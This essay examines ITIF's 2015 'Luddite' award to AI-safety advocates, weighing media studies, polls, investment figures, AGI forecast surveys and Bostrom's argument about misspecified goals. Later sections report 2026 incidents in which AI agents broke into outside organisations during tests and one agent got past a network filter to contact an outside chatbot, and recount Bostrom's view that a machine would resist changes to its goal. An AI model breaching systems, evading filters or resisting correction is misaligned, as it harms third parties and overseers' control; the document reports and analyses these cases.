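Two critics thought the prize was a bad idea whoever won it. Zachary Loeb, a librarian and writer who studies resistance to technology, attacked the 2014 round in *Warding Off General Ludd*, before AI was on the list of nominees. He found it absurd that ITIF had nominated the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, for opposing aspects of computerised health records.

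He objected mainly that ITIF treated innovation as the only thing worth having. Most of the nominees also cared about something else, such as privacy, labour conditions or the environment, and a society has to balance these against each other. He asked who profits from an innovation and who is harmed by it, giving the examples of miners who dig up the metals in electronic devices and people who live beside dumps of discarded ones. He also thought ITIF had confused groups asking a train to slow down a little with groups trying to derail it. According to his quotations from the 2014 report, ITIF attributed all ideological Luddism to a "longing for a simpler life from the past", which seems an unlikely motive for anyone who wants to settle Mars.

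Loeb's point about the train is a good one, and it applies even more to the January letter, whose signatories hadn't asked for any slowdown. He was less fair when he wrote that ITIF opposed any attempt to regulate technology. The National Rifle Association was on the 2014 list for resisting smart guns, and the winning states had used regulation to protect car dealers from a competitor. ITIF was criticizing incumbents in both cases, and it is hard to find a public interest that it was disregarding. Loeb also stressed that the original Luddites had wide popular support and that it took soldiers to defeat them. This is a reason to take their grievances seriously, but popularity doesn't show that they were right about the machines.

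Perelman compared the prize with Senator Proxmire's Golden Fleece Awards and worried mostly about how ridicule affects people. He cited Ed Catmull, a co-founder of Pixar, who thought that Proxmire had used failure "as a weapon, rather than as an agent of learning". Perelman also expected political insults to backfire, because insulted people tend to hold their views more firmly.

The comparison with Proxmire fits the award's method better than its targets. Proxmire went after scientists who depended on government grants and could lose them. Musk and Hawking had nothing to fear from an online poll, and there is no sign that either became more cautious. If the award discouraged anyone, it would have been a young AI researcher who was considering safety work and saw what ITIF called the people funding it. That is plausible, but nobody has identified such a researcher.

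Perelman also said that the premise was false, because some innovations are bad. He pointed out that terrorist networks innovate too, and asked whether it was Luddite to support the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons or the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. ITIF could answer that it says innovation is "almost always" good, which leaves room for exceptions, and that both treaties dealt with technologies already in use. The ban on blinding lasers would have been a better example. But ITIF has never explained how to recognise an exception, and the prize did not help readers do so.

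He agreed with ITIF on some things. He thought many fears about genetically modified food and electromagnetic fields were unfounded or plainly bogus, and shared its irritation with exaggerated caution. His advice was to "point out their errors" without name-calling. Atkinson had already partly followed this advice, since his report gave reasons, but people remembered the name "Luddite".

### What FLI asked for later

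ITIF's best evidence for the word came years later. Russell and Tegmark wrote in December 2015 that the goal of their movement was "not to slow down AI research". But in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. More than 31,000 people signed, including Musk.

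In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" in its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The conditions for lifting the prohibition were "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement has gathered over 134,000 signatures.

Both requests clearly meet ITIF's definition. The pause would have delayed a new generation of models by at least six months, and the prohibition would delay a technology indefinitely, since the statement sets no deadline for scientists or the public to decide. Someone who suspected in 2015 that FLI would eventually try to stop AI development has some reason to feel vindicated. Atkinson himself expected nervous legislators and small research budgets, but he did not say that the people asking for safety research would one day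 ask for a ban.

That doesn't make the label right when ITIF used it. If the definition depends on what people seek, it has to be judged by what they were seeking in 2015, which was more research. The change also follows fairly naturally from Russell and Tegmark's argument for starting early, so that the answers would be ready when people needed them. If the machines arrive faster than the answers, someone who accepts that argument can try to speed up the research or slow down the machines. In 2015 there seemed to be time to speed up the research, but by 2023 a single system could write computer code and pass law exams, and slowing down the machines had become more tempting.

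On this reading, FLI kept its aim but changed its estimate of how much time was left. The new estimate may be wrong, and FLI's change of mind is not evidence for it. ITIF could also complain that Russell and Tegmark didn't mention that their promise not to slow down research was conditional. Anyone who read their reply in 2015 would have taken the promise as a settled principle, when it was a judgement about what the situation required.

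Musk is a poor test of either reading. He signed the call for a pause in the same year he started his own AI company, xAI, so he wasn't holding back his own participation. Hawking had died in 2018, before the call.

The two requests would also allow nearly everything ITIF said it wanted from AI. Under either one, hospitals could keep using software to read scans, and factories could keep using the robots they had installed. FLI wants to stop a machine that nobody has built, whereas the Luddites broke machines that were already running. FLI resembles the Luddites more closely in its demand for public buy-in. The knitters and croppers Thompson describes could see no law by which "one man, or a few men" might ruin everyone else's trade, and they wanted a say before it happened.

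## Whether warnings endanger support for AI

Atkinson's complaint was about the effects of the warnings and did not depend on the word "Luddite". In December 2015 he wrote that a continued campaign against AI "could potentially dry up funding for AI research", in a passage quoted by The Kurzweil Library. A month later, ITIF raised the same concern about private investment. For this to happen, the warnings would have to make news coverage of AI more negative, the coverage would have to frighten the public, and legislators or investors would have to respond by spending less. Researchers have studied the first two steps fairly closely. Good spending figures also exist, at least for recent years, but they are much harder to interpret.

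### The tone of the news

The most useful study of the coverage, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), appeared in the same year as the award. It covers the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. Fast and Horvitz extracted just over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people online to rate, on a five-point scale, how optimistic or pessimistic each one was about the future of AI. The raters also marked any hopes or concerns a paragraph expressed, from a list that included better healthcare, lost jobs and humans losing control of powerful AI systems.

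Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Both kinds became much more common after 2009. The share of the paper's articles that discussed AI more than quadrupled between 2009 and 2016, according to HackerNoon's *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a popular account by one of the study's authors.

One result supports Atkinson. The share of AI articles that mentioned a loss of control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. To illustrate a parallel rise in ethical worries, Fast and Horvitz quoted a 2015 article from the newspaper on what troubled "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking", both of whom ITIF had named. But the readers marked only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years, and a mention counted if just one of three readers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked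 this lenient rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it.

The worry had also appeared in print before Musk and Hawking raised it. In 2009 the same newspaper reported that computer scientists, "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI, were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft, co-chaired the scientists' panel on AI's long-term future that year. He and Fast shared some of ITIF's concern about consequences, warning that public worries could lead to regulation "with potentially serious repercussions".

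Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested a belief close to Atkinson's, that hostile news coverage and pictures from the Terminator films caused public concern. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through a Google program that scores how positive or negative a text is, and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative. They named the belief the "Terminator Syndrome" because they thought it could discourage AI scientists from talking to journalists and the public.

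*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) criticises automatic scoring tools of this kind as black boxes whose scores are hard to interpret. Fast and Horvitz also noted that ordinary sentiment analysis does not capture optimism. An article about software that finds deadly tumours early, for example, is hopeful about AI but full of grim words. Still, Fast and Horvitz's human readers and Google's program had different faults and gave compatible answers, so it is unlikely that the news was mostly hostile to AI.

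A year after the award, ITIF (2017) analysed 250 articles on technology from three leading American newspapers and concluded that their tone had grown more pessimistic since the mid-1990s. Daniel Castro, the study's co-author, argued that media portrayals shape public opinion, which "in turn shapes the course of policymaking". The sample averages about nine articles a year and covers technology in general. It also ends in 2013, before Musk and Hawking made the remarks ITIF complained about, so those remarks can't have caused the trend.

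Hostile coverage of AI often has causes other than warnings about superintelligence. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, links the greater aversion to AI in liberal-leaning American outlets to worries that AI would magnify social biases. Coverage became more negative after George Floyd's death in 2020.

### Whether the public took fright

Polls from the time of the award are a poor guide to its effects. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2015 poll by the British Science Association, whose headline finding was that one in three people thought the rise of AI was a threat to humanity. They took this and an American poll as signs of "increasing existential fear", but noted that nobody had repeated the polls over time, and a single poll cannot show an increase. Their better evidence came from Reddit. They trained a program on the New York Times paragraphs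 to recognise talk of losing control, applied it to Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and saw a trend like the one in the newspaper. Reddit's users are not the general public, but they are closer to it than the newspaper's editors are.

*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Its title lists the four themes the researchers found in people's feelings about AI, which varied in proportion by country. Respondents widely expected AI to have a large effect on society, and they strongly supported developing it responsibly. Most of the researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in that finding. The finding is still believable, because people can worry about a technology and want it anyway, as many do with cars.

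By October 2025, three-quarters of American adults wanted strong regulation of AI development, according to a poll publicised by the Future of Life Institute, and they preferred medicine-style oversight to industry self-regulation. The institute was campaigning for restrictions, so the result deserves some caution. It also can't be combined with the British figure to show a trend, because the polls asked different questions in different countries.

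Experiments come closer to testing cause and effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the researchers Hoes and Gilardi gave people accounts of existential risk from AI, they became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about harms AI was already causing. A public event at Harvard had a larger effect, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes a survey of people who heard a talk and a two-sided conversation about the danger. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if it developed unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

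These results support the second step of Atkinson's argument, that people who hear the warnings become more worried. They don't show how long the worry lasts, and the Harvard audience was hardly typical, since half of them put the risk at 50 percent or more before anyone had spoken.

Worry about AI does not necessarily lead to smaller research budgets. Someone alarmed by Hawking might want the government to spend less on AI, or to spend more on making it safe. Similarly, voters seem to see no contradiction in the American government regulating drugs strictly while spending tens of billions of dollars a year on medical research. Later versions of ITIF's argument have put less weight on budgets. In 2017 Castro feared that gloomy reporting would produce "unwise policy interventions", and *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia* (2025) likewise argues that fear spread by the news could stunt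 AI's growth through policy and regulation. This is more plausible than the original claim, because frightened people usually ask for rules.

### What happened to the money

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a yearly total for corporate investment in AI worldwide. The total combines private investment, such as venture capital, with mergers, minority stakes and public offerings.

| Year | Global corporate investment in AI, in billions of dollars |
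|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 |
| 2014 | 19.0 |
| 2015 | 25.4 |
| 2016 | 33.8 |
| 2017 | 53.7 |
| 2019 | 103.3 |
| 2021 | 360.7 |
| 2023 | 201.0 |
| 2024 | 253.0 |
| 2025 | 581.7 |

Private investment made up $344.7 billion of the 2025 total. The series is only a rough measure of support for research, since a merger can change a company's ownership without funding any of it.

Investment grew by 31 percent in 2014, 34 percent in 2015, 33 percent in 2016 and 59 percent in 2017, without the slowdown that would be expected if the warnings of 2014 and 2015 had scared investors. The one long fall in the series, from 2021 to 2023, began before FLI called for a pause in AI training in March 2023. Investment rose again in the two years after that call, which reached a far larger audience than anything Musk said in 2014.

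Public funding, which worried Atkinson most, is harder to track. NITRD, the programme that coordinates American federal research on computing, began reporting a consolidated figure for civilian AI research only with the fiscal 2020 budget request, so there is no comparable official series for the years around the award. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* puts programmes directly related to AI at $912 million in fiscal 2021 and roughly double that, $1.9 billion, in fiscal 2023. The 2023 total rises to $3.1 billion with AI work that agencies counted under other headings, such as robotics.

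In fiscal 2024 the wider total fell slightly to just under $3 billion. Fear of AI is not the most likely explanation, though ITIF might point out that the drop followed a year of loud warnings. Congress was holding down most domestic spending at the time, and the White House asked for $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025.

Funding for controlling AI, which Atkinson thought might outlast other AI funding, was tiny in 2015. Russell and Tegmark cited $10 million from Musk for research on keeping AI beneficial and a later $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation. Even if the recipients had spent all $25 million in a single year, it would have equaled only about a tenth of one percent of corporate investment in AI in 2015.

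The largest sum in Russell and Tegmark's reply was the $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, which they called "arguably the largest AI funding initiative in history". Most of it never arrived. OpenAI (2024) says its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* gives a similar total from tax filings, $133.2 million up to 2021. OpenAI's founders first planned to raise $100 million, and by their account Musk urged them to announce a billion, in an email saying that a smaller number would sound "hopeless". OpenAI published this while Musk was suing it, but the tax filings support the amounts. Russell and Tegmark could not have known that most of the money would not arrive, but they did count a pledge as money already invested.

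### What the growth leaves open

Russell and Tegmark argued that ITIF's fears were "truly unfounded" because AI had received more investment than ever since the debate about its dangers heated up. But Atkinson claimed that AI would have less support than it would have had without the warnings, and that can be true even if investment rises. Suppose investment would have grown by 40 percent a year from 2014 to 2016 without the warnings. It would then have reached about $37.3 billion instead of $33.8 billion, so the warnings would have cost AI $3.5 billion in 2016 alone.

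The steady growth makes a very large effect unlikely, because something else would have had to offset it in the right years. To detect a smaller effect, researchers could show a warning to half of a random sample of voters, or better, of legislative staff, and compare how the two halves would divide a research budget. They could also check whether politicians cited the danger when they voted against AI funding, or whether investors who turned down AI companies gave it as a reason.

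Some critics claim the opposite, that talk of extinction attracts money to AI by making it sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the talk caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made others worry. The same objection applies to ITIF's claim, since a sudden advance can increase both fear and investment. Fear clearly did bring in money in the case of OpenAI, which Musk helped to found partly in response to the danger he saw.

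The history of AI suggests that promising too much may damage research budgets more than predicting disaster. In the New York Times, concern that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988, at the start of an "AI winter", a period when interest and funding fell. One article from that year blamed the industry's setbacks on its failure to keep its promises. Fast and Horvitz warned that high expectations could again end in "smashed hopes".

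### The failures of 2026

Russell and Tegmark predicted instead that neglecting safety might slow AI by causing "localized control failures". Their example was the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading made the fall worse.

Failures of control did slow some AI work in 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as running programs or visiting websites. Between 11 and 13 July, these agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as OpenAI described in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

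Both companies then stopped part of their work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. This method trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

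A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

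These events fit Russell and Tegmark's prediction better than Atkinson's, because the companies gave the failures as their reason for stopping. But Russell and Tegmark expected a slowdown to come from the public losing confidence, whereas here the developers acted first, and investors seem to have remained confident. On 29 September Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It is also uncertain whether more safety research in the preceding decade would have prevented the break-ins, since Anthropic blamed misconfigured tests, a kind of mistake that careful engineers also make.

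### Calls to slow down

In 2015 Russell and Tegmark could truthfully say that they did not want to slow AI research. In 2026, however, some of the people who build AI systems have issued warnings that include calls for a slower pace. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

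Atkinson's claim is easier to defend when applied to warnings like these. He no longer has to show that frightening language eventually makes legislators nervous, because a company that persuades its rivals to slow down has slowed AI directly.

So far the warnings have not persuaded the American government. Axios reported that President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails for AI within two days of Amodei's essay, and the Associated Press reported that he promised on 29 September never to "stifle" the technology. The same day he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. Atkinson had imagined politicians who would avoid AI for fear of being blamed for a catastrophe, but Trump evidently saw more risk in holding it back.

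Not everyone in the industry agreed with Amodei either. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

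## Whether it was too early to worry

Atkinson also thought the warnings came far too soon. In a passage of the December 2015 report that Gizmodo Australia quoted in full, he wrote that fully autonomous machines were "a long, long way off (more like a century than a decade)" and that this "should not be debatable". His forecast was reasonable for its time, but it was open to debate, since surveys already in print showed that AI researchers disagreed by decades about the date.

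The forecast is also vague. Sixty years is closer to a hundred than to ten, so Atkinson's wording covers any date from about 2070 onwards. He did not define full autonomy either. He had mentioned machines "smart enough to take over the world" just before, in the passage Price quoted. Surveys of researchers have usually asked about machines that can do most people's jobs, which is a much lower bar.

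### What researchers expected at the time

Bostrom co-wrote the best-known survey available in 2015. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a short version of which appeared in 2014, describes a questionnaire they sent out in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The median estimates were a 10 percent chance of such a machine by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

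The sample leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously. Seventy-two of the replies came from participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The hundred most cited authors in AI are a better check on Atkinson, although only 29 of them answered. Their median date for even odds was 2050. They also gave a 50 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next thirty years. Together these put something like superintelligence at around 2080, which is closer to Atkinson's century than to a decade.

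An older poll supports his view even more strongly. The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 100 of the 123 people who answered chose either "more than 50 years" or "never".

The largest survey of the period came six months after ITIF's report. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. This survey used a stricter definition, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of this within nine years and 50 percent within 45, or by 2061.

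Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected it in 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in 74. Someone in Washington who asked American researchers would therefore have heard a figure not far from Atkinson's.

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. The answer should have been about the same, but it was 122 years. North Americans expected the job of AI researcher to resist automation for 124 years, half a century after they expected machines to outperform people at every task. The same survey could therefore be used to support a forecast of 45 years or of more than a century, depending on the question.

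There was good reason to distrust any single date for the arrival of human-level AI, including Atkinson's. The question was far from settled, unlike whether the Earth is billions of years old. Specialists gave answers decades apart and contradicted themselves when the wording of the question changed, and estimates at ITIF's own event had run from 5 to 150 years.

### Where forecasts stand in 2026

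Researchers have since moved their forecasts in both directions. When some of the 2016 respondents answered again in 2019, the year by which they gave even odds moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers gave even odds by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey the year before.

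AI Impacts, the research group that runs these surveys, conducted the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new date as 2042. Only about 10 percent of those invited replied, which left 1,580 usable answers. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

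The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a different question of a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

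| When asked | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation | 2138 |
| 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |
| 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 |
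| 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| 2026 (experts) | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's date is later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The panel's date also assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. Allowing for the 20 percent chance that it won't, even odds fall later, in the late 2050s. The experts were very unsure, giving a one-in-four chance of a date before 2039 and the same chance of one after 2065.

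All of these dates are estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. On short-term questions, though, the experts have recently been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could finish with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR credited a new Anthropic model with 3.1 hours.

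### What eleven years can settle

A century from ITIF's report ends in 2115, so nobody can yet say whether Atkinson was right. That no superintelligent machine has arrived so far is very weak evidence in his favour. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, someone who gave even odds of one arriving by 2115 would have put the chance of reaching 2026 without one at 93 percent, and someone who gave even odds by 2035 would have put it at 68 percent.

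His reasons are easier to judge. He pointed to Watson and a learning thermostat as examples of how little AI could do, but the limits of those 2015 systems turned out to be a poor guide to what AI would be doing ten years later. By the start of 2026, the leading models were outscoring experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A high test score doesn't show that a model can act autonomously, and the report adds that experts still disagree about the extent and timing of further advances.

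Whether it was too early to worry also depends on what Atkinson meant by full autonomy, which he did not define. If he meant carrying out a long piece of work without supervision, a century was much too long. If he meant a machine that could take over the world, his forecast still stands.

Researchers' survey answers have clearly shifted away from his position since 2019, but this shows only that they changed their minds. They moved their forecast date fourteen years later in one period and thirteen years earlier in another, so they may well move it again.

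### ITIF's reading of Bostrom

Atkinson thought the worry was premature. He supported this view by summarizing *Superintelligence* as a book in which machines' goals come to clash with ours and the machines "seek to enslave or exterminate us". He described the event people feared as Skynet "becoming self-aware".

ITIF's summary is right about the scale of the danger but wrong about its cause. Miles Brundage, then at Arizona State University, reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* a few months before ITIF's report. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) explained that Bostrom argues the default outcome of building a superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic.

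Bostrom feared the damage a very capable machine could do by pursuing a carelessly chosen goal. Intelligence does not prevent this. Brundage, for example, imagines an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard.

Brundage compares the machine to a genie that would "do what we asked, not what we wished we had asked". He quotes Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, who said that an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". That machine has no wish to enslave anyone, and it doesn't need to be self-aware to carry out its instructions.

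ITIF's summary also suggests that the machine's goals change as it becomes more intelligent. In Bostrom's account, the goal is wrong from the start, and this harmless mistake becomes dangerous as the machine grows more capable. He even expects the machine to resist changes to its original goal.

Giving a machine a badly chosen goal is a design fault, so engineers have to know how to avoid it before they build the machine. If the danger were instead that a machine might become conscious and turn on its makers, people could reasonably wait for signs of consciousness.

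ITIF kept the same reading in its 2016 report on AI myths, which described "Skynet"-like machines that decide the world is better off without people. It replied that AI systems are "no different than shovels or tractors". That is a fair answer to the fear of malice, since tools have no ill will. It doesn't address Bostrom's concern, because he was writing about machines that, unlike shovels, would choose their own means to an end.

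Brundage had already complained that newspaper articles missed the point when they tried to debunk such fears by citing the limitations of existing AI. Bostrom, he wrote, thought highly intelligent machines might be decades away or more and still wanted research to begin. In *A Difficult Topic*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2015) said that machines were "currently very bad at thinking" outside narrow areas. He thought there was little information about how far off superintelligence was, and recommended spreading one's estimate over a broad range of dates. He could have accepted a century as one possibility among many.

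Brundage listed several stronger objections to the book. Bostrom describes the growth of a machine's intelligence as depending on the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of doing so. Once the machine supplies most of the effort, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. But if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort, growth doesn't accelerate.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought this quite possible and suspected that growing complexity might form "a kind of wall". He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project could hardly get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey, found surprisingly little evidence that spending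 more on a technology makes it advance much faster.

If these critics are right, people will probably have more time to notice and correct mistakes. This argument would have supported Atkinson's advice to wait far better than anything he said about Skynet.

### The argument for starting early

The argument for early safety research assumes that the arrival date of superintelligence is uncertain, that the research is slow, and that nobody could repair the damage afterwards. It doesn't require superintelligence to be close. In the Future of Life Institute's reply, Russell and Tegmark wrote that the hardest research questions might take decades to answer.

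Suppose superintelligence has a 1 percent chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half after 69 years. Someone who believed this could honestly say that superintelligence was more like a century away than a decade.

Suppose safety research takes 20 years. If work starts at once, the chance that AI arrives before the research is finished is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 percent. If work starts ten years later, it finishes in year 30 and the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent. The delay adds 8 percentage points to the risk of being unprepared, even though the median wait for AI is 69 years.

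The figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the true yearly chance or how long the research would take. Being unprepared might also not lead to catastrophe. If it did so only one time in twenty, the ten-year delay would add about 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Even that small increase would justify a good deal of spending on research if the catastrophe were human extinction.

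If the median wait is Atkinson's century, the yearly chance falls to about 0.7 percent. But the chance of being unprepared is still 13 percent with an immediate start and 19 percent with a ten-year delay.

The argument would have failed if Atkinson had known that superintelligence was at least fifty years away, because research that took twenty years could then have waited until the 2040s without adding risk. A best guess of a century was therefore not enough to support his conclusion. He also needed to be nearly certain that superintelligence would not come much sooner, and his only support for that was his assertion that the matter "should not be debatable".

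He could also have defended waiting by arguing that there would be plenty of warning. In the example, the danger arrives without warning and is as likely to come next year as in fifty years. Real progress might be easier to see coming, in which case society could begin the research when machines began to look capable. Russell doubted this on ITIF's panel, warning that "breakthroughs could be happening at any time", according to CIO's *The Terminator question*.

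Many researchers saw no conflict between expecting a distant date and starting work on AI's risks early, and Atkinson had seen none on the June panel. Respondents to the 2016 survey put the date with even odds 45 years away, yet 48 percent of them wanted society to give research on AI's risks a higher priority, and 12 percent wanted a lower one. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. In AI Impacts' latest round, according to Portfolio, the median was 10 percent for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

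### Preparing for the wrong machine

Early researchers might also spend years making the wrong kind of system safe. Nobody in 2015 knew how a highly capable AI would work, and a method for controlling one design may be useless for another.

A safety researcher who relied on the most popular answer in the 2012–13 survey might have spent a decade preparing for a kind of machine that nobody built. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence and let them choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48 percent. Artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, received 40 percent, and large datasets 36 percent. About a third of the respondents expected a contribution from methods that were still completely unknown.

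Floridi thought the effort would be misdirected for a more basic reason. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* he called true AI "utterly implausible". His example of a mistake that deserved attention instead was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew from Twitter in March 2016 after 16 hours because it had absorbed the abuse people sent it and was praising Hitler. Though not superintelligent, Tay is also a small example of the problem Bostrom wanted people to study, because its makers built it to learn from conversation and did not foresee what it would learn.

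The case for starting early weakens if some of the early work is wasted, but it holds unless nearly all of that work is. In the invented example, if work done in the first ten years were worth half as much as later work, the research would finish in year 25. The chance that AI arrives first would then be 22 percent, compared with 26 percent for waiting. If the early work were worth nothing, starting early would be no safer than waiting and would waste money. Early work could even do harm if it committed the field to a mistaken approach.

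Bostrom's reply doesn't depend on early results being correct. He wanted to recruit talented people so that they would be "already in place" when the nature of the problem became clearer. A mathematician who spends five years on the wrong design still learns how to look for loopholes in a goal, and can train students who will work on the right design. Bostrom had an interest in saying so, since $1.5 million of Musk's $10 million for safety research was to go to a centre he led. His reply is still sensible, because a field can change its methods faster than it can train its first generation of researchers.

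Some of the worries of 2015 also turned out not to depend much on how the machine was designed. A machine can pursue a badly specified goal whether it uses hand-written rules or a neural network, and Wiener had described this problem in 1960. People can now look for it in working systems. An unplanned case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into a real company during an evaluation.

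Researchers have also studied whether new abilities appear without warning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models abruptly became better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, although they might have been expected to improve gradually as they grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and they do not yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Addition is harmless, but anyone who plans to start safety work only when dangerous abilities are close is assuming that those abilities can be predicted.
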